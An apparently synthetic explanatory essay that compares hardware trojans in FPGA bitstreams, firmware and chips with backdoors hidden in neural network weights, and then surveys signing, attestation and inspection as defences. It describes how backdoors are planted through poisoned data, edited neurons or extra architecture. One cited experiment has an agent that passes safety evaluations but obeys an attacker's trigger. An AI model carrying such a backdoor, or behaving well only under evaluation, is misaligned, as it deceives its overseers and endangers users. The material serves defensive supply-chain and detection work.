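# FPGA Bitstreams, Firmware and Hardware Trojans as Precedents for Opaque Model Weights

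## What bitstreams, firmware, netlists and model weights have in common

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Together with the network's architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations applied to an input, they determine the network's output. A company that buys or downloads a trained model receives the weights in a file called a checkpoint, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Someone who took part in the training, or who altered the file afterwards, could therefore have hidden a behavior in it that appears only in response to a particular input.

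For decades, most chips, the files that configure them and the software inside devices have reached users in a form that few people can read. Engineers have developed methods for keeping hidden malicious functions out of them and for detecting any that get in. How much those methods help with model weights depends on how similar weights are to chips, configuration files and device software.

### What each artifact contains

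A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the owner can configure, and reconfigure, after manufacture. The *Glossary* of Project X-Ray, an open effort to document bitstream files, defines a bitstream as binary data that goes directly into an FPGA to configure it. An engineer at an equipment maker describes how a circuit should behave in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and software turns that code into a bitstream. The customer typically gets only the bitstream, stored in a memory chip inside the product.

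Firmware is software stored in a device that starts or controls its hardware. One example is the BIOS, the first program a personal computer runs at power-on. Programmers write most firmware in C, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and the vendor usually ships the instructions without the C source code. Firmware and bitstreams overlap. In Project IceStorm, Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser worked out the bitstream format of the Lattice iCE40, a family of small FPGAs. One of the project's tools replaces a firmware image inside a bitstream without changing the circuit around it. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report to the US Secretary of Defense by the advisers on the Defense Science Board, counts an FPGA's configuration as firmware and finds that standard parts gave it limited protection against tampering.

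A netlist lists a circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. It comes between the hardware description code and the finished product, which is either a bitstream or a chip whose function is fixed at manufacture. In the IceStorm tool chain, a program called Yosys converts Verilog into a netlist, another program places the gates on the FPGA and routes the wires, and a packing tool writes the bitstream. For a fixed chip, software turns the netlist into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how most design companies, which own no modern factory, send the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The customer receives the chip but no file. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) lists design houses, foundries, sellers of ready-made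 circuit blocks and vendors of design software among the parties that could have a motive to insert a malicious change during this process.

For weights, a formula is the quickest introduction. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write one layer of a network as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers coming out of the previous layer, wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and φ is a fixed function. A person chooses the architecture: how many layers, how wide, which φ. Training sets the w and the b. An optimizer adjusts them over and over so that the outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of examples. Finding the best possible weights is intractable in general, so training relies on heuristics and stops at weights that work well enough. The developer then releases the checkpoint to companies or individuals who run it as it is or train it further.

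Unlike firmware, model weights are opaque even to their maker. A firmware vendor who withholds the C source still has it, and a large customer or a court might get to see it. Weights have no such source. Their maker has only the training data, the training code and the log of the run, and could read every line of them without learning what any one weight does.

### Sixteen bits and one weight

Much of an FPGA's logic sits in lookup tables, small memories that hold the output for every combination of inputs. A four-input table takes 2⁴ = 16 bits, one for each combination. Project IceStorm's *LOGIC Tile Documentation* lists which configuration bit corresponds to each combination in the iCE40.

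The project's worked example is a circuit of one line, `assign y = a & b`, which is Verilog for an output y that is 1 only when a and b are both 1. The tools put it into a single lookup table with the contents 0001000000000000. Signals a and b go to two of the table's inputs, and the chip holds the two unused inputs at 0, so only the first four bits matter. Suppose someone flips the second bit:

| b | a | Position in the table | AND | After the flip |
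|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1st bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2nd bit | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3rd bit | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4th bit | 1 | 1 |

The contents are now 0101000000000000. Only one of the 16 combinations has changed, a = 1 with b = 0, but y now follows a and ignores b. If a stood for a valid badge and b for a correct code, the door would open with the badge alone. Flipping any of the last twelve bits would have no effect here, because the unused inputs never select those rows.

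An engineer can also turn a bitstream back into Verilog. Given the original bitstream, IceStorm's decoder returns `y = b ? a : 0`, meaning "a if b is 1, otherwise 0", which describes the same gate in different words. Decoding works because each bit has a fixed meaning. According to Project IceStorm's *iCE40 LP384 Overview*, the configuration bits mean the same thing in all tiles (the repeated blocks that make up the chip) of a given type. Bits that select which wire feeds an input are less local than those of a lookup table, since flipping one can reconnect part of the circuit, but the documentation still lists which wire each setting selects.

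Nothing comparable exists for a neural network. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, draw a very small one, with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output:

h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂)

h₂ = φ(w₁₂x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

o = φ(wₒ₁h₁ + wₒ₂h₂)

If all six weights are 1 and φ passes positive numbers through unchanged, the output for positive inputs is 2(x₁ + x₂). Raising w₁₁ from 1 to 1.1 changes the output to 2(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₁, so the input (1, 1) gives 4.1 instead of 4, and (3, 0.5) gives 7.3 instead of 7. The output changes for every positive input, mostly by a little. A large model has billions of such weights, and no manual lists what each one is for. Training doesn't assign a purpose to an individual weight like w₁₁, and another run from a different starting point would give it a different value.

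### Triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Clements and Lao divide it into a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once activated. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, gives a kill switch and an information leak as example payloads. The altered lookup table is a poor trojan because a tester has only four cases to try and would find it at once. A competent attacker picks a condition that ordinary use and tests almost never produce.

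A model backdoor has the same two parts, a trigger and a payload. Gu and colleagues define a backdoored network as one that does well on most inputs, including those the buyer holds back for checking, but makes errors on inputs with a secret property the attacker chose. In their example, a certain sticker on a stop sign (the trigger) makes a street-sign reader label the sign as a speed-limit sign (the payload).

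Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *PoTrojan*, built a small example that closely resembles the flipped bit. Their network converts a four-bit number into a decimal one, so it too has 16 possible inputs. They added one neuron that fires only if the four bits sum to 4, and connected it to the output with a weight of −1. On 1111, the output falls from 14.922 to 13.922, so the network answers 14 instead of 15. On the other 15 inputs, the output is unchanged to three decimal places. A network can therefore carry a change as narrow as a flipped bit, provided somebody builds it in. However, Zou and colleagues needed an extra neuron with a custom activation function, and a customer who had specified the architecture could notice both. Gu and colleagues attempted the harder task of hiding the trigger and payload in the weights alone, using an architecture that the customer dictates.

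*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes backdoors planted in the training data, in the weights and in the architecture. Poisoned data acts through the weights it produces, so data and weight backdoors both end up in the weights file. An architectural backdoor is an extra branch in the network's graph of operations, and it can survive complete retraining.

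A golden reference is a chip, design file or model known to be clean, which an examiner compares with a suspect one. White-box access means access to a model's weights, and black-box access means access to its outputs only. Testing a chip through its pins is black-box access, while grinding it open and photographing the transistors gives something like white-box access.

Liu and colleagues point to a difference between digital circuits and neural networks that makes networks harder to examine. When a digital circuit gives a wrong answer, it is faulty, and somebody will want to know why. A neural network only approximates its task and its users tolerate occasional mistakes, so a wrong output is not in itself grounds for suspicion.

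### The four side by side

| | FPGA bitstream | Firmware | Netlist, and the chip made from it | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable source | Hardware description code | Source code, mostly C | Hardware description code | None; only training data, training code and a training run |
| Written specification | Usually, for the circuit; often none in public for the file format | Often, for what the device should do | Yes, down to the single gate | A general aim and some test scores |
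| Exact reproducibility | Usually, with the same tools and settings | Possible, if the vendor controls the build closely | Good for the netlist; chips vary physically | Rare for large models |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the netlist; a factory for the chip | Almost nothing |
| Cost of inspection | Low where someone has documented the format, high elsewhere | Moderate, but skilled work | Very high for the chip | Low for reading the numbers, very high for explaining them |
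| Replacement after delivery | Load a new file | Install an update, if the device allows it | Fit a new chip | Load a new file; old copies stay in circulation |

The iCE40 is unusually well documented. Xilinx, a much larger FPGA maker, has no public documentation of how its tools generate bitstreams, according to *Project X-Ray*, Brigham Young University's summary of the project of that name. Outsiders have therefore had to work out which bit controls which element. Xilinx's obscurity is a commercial choice, and patient outsiders can undo it.

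Chips are hard to inspect for physical reasons. Puschner and colleagues milled and etched four chips from the back and imaged regions of one to two square millimeters under an electron microscope, which took about 23 to 53 hours per chip. The procedure generally ruins the chip, so an examiner can check only a sample and must infer the state of the rest of the batch. X-ray methods leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues report that these methods so far either need a particle accelerator as the light source or produce images that are too coarse. No one can patch a trojan out of silicon after fabrication.

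Weights are distributed like bitstreams and firmware, as files that are easy to copy and replace. Any two copies of a checkpoint are identical to the last bit, whereas no two chips are exactly alike. The top rows of the table show where the resemblance ends. A bitstream comes from a text that states what the circuit should do, and an examiner who has that text can identify deviations from it. An examiner of weights has no such text and has to decide what counts as wrong behavior without it.

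### How the trojan passed from chips to models

The idea reached machine learning largely from the chip industry. In February 2005 the Defense Science Board warned that the manufacture of advanced chips was leaving the United States. A full-scale plant cost close to three billion dollars, so building one made sense mainly for foundries that could spread the expense over many customers, and most of the leading foundries were abroad. The Pentagon had little leverage as a customer because defense made up 1 or 2 percent of the market for integrated circuits, down from 7 percent in the 1970s. The board feared that "Trojan horses" might turn up in chips for military systems. It said that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find them, and concluded that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." Puschner and colleagues credit the Department of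 Defense with the first public discussion of hardware trojans, in 2005.

Twelve years later, two American university groups described the equivalent for neural networks within about two months of each other. *BadNets* came from New York University in August 2017. One of its three authors, Siddharth Garg, had already worked on chips from untrusted factories. NYU's *Hardware Security*, an overview of his group's research, lists a 2013 paper on dividing a chip between foundries so that none gets the whole design, and a 2016 paper on detecting trojans in deployed chips. *BadNets* relies more on comparisons with software supply chains than with chips.

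Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, using ordinary images and copies with one bright pixel added in the corner and a label chosen by the attacker. Across 90 versions of this attack, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell. When the trigger pixel was present, the network gave the attacker's label more than 99.9 percent of the time. The researchers also trained detectors for American street signs. These misclassified over 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger was in the picture, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of a detector trained only on clean images. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

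They also tested what happens when a customer adapts the model to a new task. After its final layers were retrained on Swedish signs, one detector scored 74.9 percent on clean images and 61.6 percent on images with the trigger. The customer would have seen only the clean-image score, which was higher than that of the baseline model without a backdoor.

*Neural Trojans*, from the University of Maryland, followed in October and uses the language of chip design throughout. It treats the trained network as an "IP," the chip trade's word for a ready-made design block that one company buys from another, and the vendor as the attacker. Liu and colleagues explicitly compare neural trojans with hardware trojans, because in both cases the system behaves correctly on the vast majority of inputs and the trojan activates in rare conditions. In 2018 Clements and Lao designed a hardware trojan for the chip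 that runs a network. Tampering with an average of 0.03 percent of the neurons in one layer was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen image. US agencies later assembled a test collection of compromised models under the name TrojAI. This history explains why researchers in both fields speak of triggers and payloads, but it is weak evidence that a defense from one field will work in the other.

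Gu and colleagues asked for signed models from trusted sources, methods for detecting backdoors in finished networks, and outsourced training whose integrity the customer can rely on. These remedies correspond to three competing views of what protects a model's user. Supporters of signing and attestation argue that weights need what firmware already has, a cryptographic signature that ties the file to its publisher and signed evidence from the device of which file it loaded. Supporters of inspection argue that weights are easier to search than chips, because an examiner can read every number exactly and run as many tests as the budget allows without damaging anything. Supporters of production controls argue that a careful insider can defeat both the signature and the search, so assurance has to come from the data, code, people and machines that made the weights. The three groups disagree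 about whether someone who holds only the finished file can establish that it is clean and, if not, how far back in its production the checks have to reach.

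## The view that weights should be signed and attested like firmware

When a laptop starts, it checks that its firmware comes from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since. Nobody expects the owner to read the firmware. Supporters of signing want model weights to be treated the same way, with a known signer, a hash of the files, and loading software that rejects files that fail the check.

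The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs the main project for signing models, which is led by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. OpenSSF says signing is needed because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the fullest argument for the view. CoSAI is an industry group whose technical steering committee has chairs from Anthropic and IBM. At the most basic level of protection the paper describes, a company treats models as "opaque binary artifacts requiring cryptographic protection."

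A buyer who can't read a model's weights, and usually can't see its training data, can still decide which producers to trust. The producer signs a claim about the model, the buyer checks the signature, and if the claim later proves false, the buyer stops trusting that producer.

A signature can catch tampering that standard safety evaluations miss. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model, without retraining it. The AI agent running on that model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but executed an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, which could be as ordinary as a change of date. The attacker needs to be able to modify the stored weights, and a compromised account or storage system could be enough for that.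 If the developer had signed the file beforehand, a single hash check would expose the edit without anyone having to find the trigger. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that this is why it matters where a model came from.

### Hashes, signatures and the boot chain

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. But a hash published next to the file offers little protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

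A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. An attacker can still hash an altered file but can't produce a valid signature for the new hash.

Secure boot repeats this check at every stage as a computer starts. The processor first runs a small program that an attacker can't easily change, often because it sits in read-only memory. This program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, which in turn checks the operating system's kernel before loading it. Every later check depends on the first program, which engineers call the root of trust.

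Measured boot keeps a record instead of stopping the machine. Before one stage starts the next, it hashes it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a security chip, typically a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM holds the record in a platform configuration register (PCR). Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then computes

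`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero, the bootloader's hash is m₁ and the kernel's hash is m₂. After the bootloader, the register holds P₁ = H(0 || m₁), and after the kernel it holds P₂ = H(P₁ || m₂). A tampered kernel has another hash, so the register ends at a value other than P₂. Once running, that kernel can submit more measurements, but to get back to P₂ it would have to find one that makes the hash come out at exactly that value, which is computationally infeasible. Loading the same programs in a different order also changes the result. One short number therefore fixes the whole sequence.

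The record is only as reliable as the programs that contribute to it. *RFC 9334* points out that a TPM doesn't inspect software itself, so another component has to supply the measurements. A malicious bootloader could submit a false hash for the kernel, but it couldn't hide itself, because the firmware measured it before it ran.

### Reporting the record to someone else

*RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, describes remote attestation, the procedure by which one machine checks what another has loaded. The attester is the machine being examined. The verifier evaluates its evidence, and the relying party uses the result to determine how to respond. For example, a bank's server, as a relying party, might refuse to deal with a machine in an unknown state. The verifier compares the evidence against expected measurements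 called reference values, which usually come from the manufacturer.

With a TPM, the exchange typically goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the attester a fresh random number, so that an old answer won't do.
2. The attester's TPM signs the random number together with the contents of its registers, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature, relying on a statement from the chip's manufacturer that the key belongs to a genuine TPM.
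4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The relying party receives the result and applies its own policy, for example by admitting the machine to a network.

Birkholz and colleagues note that some documents call reference values "golden measurements." "Golden" means less here than in research on hardware trojans, because a golden measurement is just the hash of a file that somebody approved.

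*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-193, sets out how these mechanisms should work together to provide protection, detection and recovery. Regenscheid's 2017 draft defines protection as keeping firmware and its critical data intact, for example by accepting only authentic updates. Detection means noticing when either has been corrupted, and recovery means restoring them to an intact state. *Signed Recovery*, a page on PC firmware, gives examples of each. Signed updates and Intel's BIOS Guard provide protection, Intel's Boot Guard helps with detection, and a recovery image repairs the damage. The recovery image also needs a signature, because otherwise an attacker could damage the firmware on purpose and have the machine restore the attacker's version.

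In practice, a machine can detect corruption only as a difference from an approved version. If the vendor's own release contains a malicious function, the machine will pass that function as valid, protect it and restore it after a failure.

### Bitstream encryption and the Starbleed flaw

Someone with access to a device can often read or replace the bitstream in its memory chip. The large FPGA vendors introduced bitstream encryption around 2000. The equipment maker stores a secret key in the FPGA and ships the bitstream encrypted, and the FPGA decrypts it at power-on. Encryption keeps competitors from copying the design, but keeping trojans out also requires authentication, a check that the bitstream comes from someone who holds the right key. In Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs, the bitstream carries an authentication code computed with a secret key (an HMAC). The FPGA recomputes the code and rejects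 the bitstream if the codes don't match.

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) described a flaw, which became known as Starbleed, that broke both the encryption and the authentication of the 7-Series. Besides the circuit, a bitstream contains commands to the FPGA's configuration logic. The 7-Series carried out these commands as it decrypted them and checked the authentication code only at the end. By altering a command, the researchers made the FPGA put decrypted content where they could read it. The FPGA then detected the wrong code and reset itself, but the content had already leaked. Each round exposed 32 bits, and the researchers recovered one whole bitstream in 3 hours and 42 minutes. The authentication key was inside the encrypted part, so reading that part also let them forge bitstreams that the FPGA accepted as genuine. The attack needs no expensive equipment,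 only access to a configuration interface, which in some systems is reachable over a network.

The researchers told Xilinx about the flaw on September 24, 2019, and the company confirmed it the next day. The faulty logic is part of the silicon, so no update can repair it. Paar said in a statement from Ruhr University Bochum (2020) that only replacing the chip removes the flaw. The affected 7-Series brought in around 35 percent of Xilinx's revenue, according to the company's 2018 annual report. The attack didn't work on the newer UltraScale chips.

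The attack worked because the FPGA did the right check too late, so nobody had to break the encryption algorithm or the hash function. Ender and colleagues conclude that a secure design validates all data cryptographically before interpreting it.

Software that loads models can make the same mistake. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, lets a file contain code that runs when the file is opened. If a server opens a pickled checkpoint before comparing its hash, malicious code may already have run. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries endorsed, recommends formats that hold only weights and no executable code. CoSAI wants users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory. A check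 only at download misses later changes to the file on a company's own disks, and the Microsoft experiment assumed that kind of access. Unlike Xilinx, the makers of model loaders can fix the order of steps with an update.

### Signing a model

A firmware image is often a single file, but a large model comes as many weight files, called shards, plus a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. Signing each file separately would make the signatures tedious to check. It would also let an attacker combine a tokenizer from one version with weights from another, since both would have valid signatures.

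The OpenSSF project therefore signs the collection as a whole. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model is unchanged. The user first checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a signer they trust. They then hash the files on disk and compare each hash with the manifest, and verification fails if even one shard differs.

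Verifying signed weights can be slow because the files are large. One Llama 3.1 model that NVIDIA's catalog marks as signed is 131.43 gigabytes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing it takes over two minutes. That delay hardly matters after a download, but it adds up if hundreds of servers hash the model at each restart. CoSAI suggests hashing files in parallel, and the largest ones in portions. A user who needs only some of the files can verify just those.

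A private key can leak, and whoever has it can then sign anything. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, reduces the risk with certificates that expire shortly after use. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate for that identity and signs, and a public transparency log records the event. Entries can be added to the log but not silently deleted, so a publisher can watch it for signatures it didn't make. The log also makes it harder to secretly give one customer a special version, because that version would need its own public entry. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the tool for signing models. The OMS format also accepts ordinary certificates and plain keys, and publishers who use those don't have to log anything.

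None of this helps a customer who uses a model over the internet and never holds the file. That customer would need an attested inference server. The server would be the attester, the customer's software would be the relying party, and the developer's signed manifest would supply the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues describe a kernel that measures an application before starting it, and the application could extend that chain by measuring the weights before loading them. The customer would then have evidence that the server had loaded the released version, although the measurement wouldn't cover later changes to the weights in memory.

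The one machine-learning example in *RFC 9334* uses attestation for a different purpose, to keep a model secret. A device maker wants to protect its model from attackers, possibly including its own customers, so it releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation. Attestation can protect the developer from the user or the user from the operator, depending on who the relying party is.

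### What is in use

Among the large distributors, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 and was the first major model hub to offer signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing tool in April 2025. By July, Google's hub Kaggle had also integrated the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

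Governments and standards bodies have taken similar positions. The European standards organization ETSI (2025) requires developers and operators of AI systems to have ways to track and authenticate their models and data and to manage versions. It also says operators should be able to restore a known good state, which resembles NIST's idea of recovery. AI News reports that the ETSI standard requires developers to provide cryptographic hashes for model components. TechInformed reports that guidance from NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommends digital signatures and a registry of verified model versions.

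The weak point is the load path. A PC with secure boot turned on checks signatures automatically, but people who use models mostly have to check them themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, its software for running models, automatically compares checksums of downloaded files but leaves signature checking to the user as a separate step. A checksum will catch a damaged download, but whether it catches a malicious one depends on where the expected value came from.

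NVIDIA's instructions have the user fetch the model, the signature and the company's certificate from NGC's own services, so an intruder who controlled those services could deceive even a careful user by replacing all three. It would be safer to obtain the certificate once through another channel and keep it, much as a PC maker builds the key into the machine.

| Practice | Firmware and bitstreams | Model weights |
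|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature or authentication code | Common | All NVIDIA's own models in NGC; format also integrated into Kaggle; voluntary for most publishers |
| Automatic check before loading | Secure boot; FPGAs with bitstream authentication | Usually a separate step for the user |
| Public log of signatures | Uncommon | Available through Sigstore, optional |
| Signed record of how the file came about | Uncommon | Recommended by CoSAI; planned for the OMS format |
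| Attestation of the loaded file | Available on machines with a TPM | Architecture exists; CoSAI treats the link with confidential computing as future work |
| Return to a known good version | NIST guidelines | Recommended by ETSI |

Confidential computing, in the table's fifth row, means running a program in a part of the hardware that shields it even from the machine's operator.

On this evidence, the technology for signing model files is established, but only a minority of publishers use it, and most of the parts that would make it resemble secure boot are not yet in place.

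### Copies that no longer match the signature

Most PC owners run exactly the firmware image that the manufacturer signed, but people who download model weights tend to change them. They quantize a model (store its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a cheaper machine), fine-tune it on their own data, or merge its weights with those of another model. Each change produces a file with a different hash, so the original signature no longer matches, and the failed check looks the same whether the cause was a harmless conversion or an attack. If most copies in use are derived ones, critics can fairly question the value of signing the original.

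Proponents reply that whoever transforms a model should sign the result, along with a statement of how it was made. CoSAI asks for a new signature after retraining, fine-tuning, distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), quantization or any other alteration. It proposes a fixed form for the statements, in which identity A attests that model X resulted from process P with inputs I. Suppose a developer signs model M. A hosting company quantizes it and signs the statement "Q resulted from quantizing M with this tool and these settings." A hospital supplier fine-tunes Q on medical records and signs "F resulted from fine-tuning Q on this dataset." A hospital that receives F can check the supplier's signature, find the hash of Q in the statement, check the hosting company's signature, and so trace F back to M. A merged model has two or more parents, so its trail branches.

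How useful such a record is depends on the operation. Quantization is often a fixed calculation, so anyone with M, the tool and the settings can repeat it and check whether the result is Q. Fine-tuning is harder to verify because the hospital would need the medical records and the supplier's exact training setup. In practice, the hospital would have to take the supplier's word that it used only the named dataset. The final product is then only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy party in the chain, and a reputable name at the start could mislead people about the rest.

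Records can also be incomplete. If the hosting company signs nothing, the hospital can trace F only as far as Q. CoSAI expects such gaps to be common because partners will adopt signing at different speeds, and it recommends keeping whatever partial verification remains possible. The OMS format doesn't yet record such histories. Maruseac and colleagues describe fields for training data, model version and hardware as future work. C2PA, a group known for its tamper-evident labels on photos and video, also proposes credentials for models in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which has a separate section on fine-tuning.

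Even so, an incomplete record is better than none. Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor tends to change a few groups of weights a lot. A signed statement at least identifies the base model the supplier claims to have used and makes the supplier accountable for that claim.

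The objection therefore succeeds against a scheme that signs only original releases. When applied to signed histories, the objection is mainly that too few people use them. Fine-tuning is an exception, because the record contains a claim that outsiders can rarely check.

### A valid signature on a malicious model

A more basic objection is that a signature identifies a file but carries no information about its behavior. A dishonest trainer could sign a backdoored model like Gu and colleagues' street-sign detector. The customer's verification would succeed, the server would attest to loading the file on the manifest, and the trigger would still work. Malicious updates to ordinary software have already carried valid signatures.

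CoSAI, which supports signing, acknowledges that it doesn't by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and says that producers have to add testing and documentation. NCSC New Zealand likewise notes that hashes and signatures on training data verify only that the data matches what the source published, so they don't detect changes made before publication. CoSAI would also let producers sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. A signed score adds little protection against backdoors, because a well-made backdoor doesn't change the score.

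They reply that a signature reduces the number of possible sources of a backdoor. Without one, a backdoor could come from the developer, the hub, a mirror site, the company's storage administrator or an intruder at any of these. If users check the signature, a hub or an intruder on the user's network can no longer alter the model unnoticed. A backdoor could still come from the people and machines that handled the weights before signing, or from anyone who can obtain the signing key.

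The list shrinks more when the model is signed earlier. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing as early as possible and again at release. NVIDIA describes signing just before publication, after training, optimization and packaging. Someone with access during those steps could alter the weights, and the company would then sign the altered version. A signature at the end of training would expose later tampering, but it wouldn't protect against poisoned data or a dishonest training team.

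Supporters also argue that signing makes recall possible. The manifest identifies each exact version of a model by a single hash. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a widely used model, the publisher can announce that version's hash, companies can search their inventories for it, and loading software can refuse to load it. If the signed histories exist, companies can also find quantized and fine-tuned descendants, which a search for the original hash would miss. They can then go back to an earlier version, as ETSI recommends.

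This is an advantage over chips. But the recall reaches only users whose software checks for withdrawn versions, and people who never check will keep their copies of open-weight models. Somebody also has to find the backdoor first. CoSAI's idea that buyers will stop trusting a producer whose claims prove false also depends on detection, so a producer who hides a backdoor well enough keeps its customers and reputation.

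## The view that weights can be inspected, and more easily than chips

A publisher can recall a backdoored model only after someone has found the backdoor. Supporters of inspection believe examiners can find many backdoors by studying the weights. In their view, a file stays opaque only until someone has both a reason to decode it and the means. Outsiders have already decoded bitstreams, chips and firmware that the makers never meant to explain, and some properties of weights make them easier to examine.

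### Decoding a bitstream format

FPGA makers that keep the bitstream format secret still have to give customers the software that produces bitstreams. Anyone with that software can change one detail of a circuit, regenerate the bitstream and see which bits changed. Project X-Ray automates this for Xilinx's 7-Series with scripts called fuzzers, which generate a huge number of designs in which one property of the chip is either on or off, then compare the resulting bitstreams.

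Suppose a fuzzer makes 40 designs and switches a feature on or off at random in each. An unrelated bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance, about one in a trillion, of matching the pattern by accident. Even among ten million bits, a false match is very unlikely. Real bits are less independent, because switching on one feature often makes the software change others, so fuzzers need many more designs.

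How much work it takes to document a bitstream format depends on the chip. The developers of Project IceStorm chose the iCE40 because it has few kinds of tiles and a regular structure. It was also available on a $22 development board, according to Hackaday's *Reverse Engineering Lattice's ICE40 FPGA Bitstream*. They published a first version in March 2015, added the larger 8K chips that July, and are now "pretty confident" that their documentation of the 1K and 8K chips is complete. The 7-Series takes more work. Running all of Project X-Ray's fuzzers takes significant time, and its developers began with a single part, the Artix-7 50T.

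Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that these two projects are the only usable public tools for turning bitstreams back into netlists. Neither is complete. Many of the published methods rely on controlling individual elements in isolation, which newer vendor software no longer allows. A vendor can therefore make decoding harder, but can't prevent it as long as customers need to generate bitstreams.

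### From gates to an explanation

Decoding the format gives the examiner a netlist, which somebody still has to understand. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) describes this work on an iCE40 chip, which Apple calls Maggie, in the iPhone 7. The chip's bitstream came unencrypted with the phone's publicly available firmware. The researchers extended IceStorm's documentation, wrote a converter and obtained a netlist of 5,046 gates. They later repaired 36 places by hand where a wire had no source or no destination.

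A netlist like this has no modules, names or numbers, only one-bit signals. The researchers' programs searched it for recurring structures, such as the chains of gates that make up an adder. With these programs and manual work, the researchers assigned 83 percent of the gates to known structures. The control logic was too entangled to separate, so they fitted a small circuit board between the chip and the phone, recorded the signals going in and out, and replayed them in a simulation of the netlist. They could then follow real data through the circuit and write a Python script that did the same calculations. A signal-processing expert worked out from the script how the chip controls the motor that makes the iPhone's home button seem to click.

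The analysis took months, mainly because the team had to build its own tools. With those tools, a step that had taken several weeks took days, and the team explained a second, similar design in a few days. This drop in effort is what matters most to supporters of inspection. The first examination of a new kind of artifact takes a lot of work, and later ones take less because they reuse its tools.

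The cost of inspecting manufactured chips has not fallen in the same way. Recovering a full netlist means removing and photographing every layer, with equipment that Karadağ and colleagues say costs millions of dollars. The examiner also needs several samples of the same chip, because a mistake in removing a layer can't be undone. Only four of the publications they reviewed deal with the type of transistor that entered production around 2012, and none deal with its successor from around 2022. Published methods therefore can't properly verify the most advanced chips made today.

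The field's claims also deserve some caution. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, largely because most researchers publish neither their tools nor their data.

### The engine software that recognized a test

Firmware is much easier to read than silicon. A disassembler translates the machine instructions into readable form, and a decompiler tries to reconstruct something like the original C code. Compilation removes the names and comments but keeps the logic.

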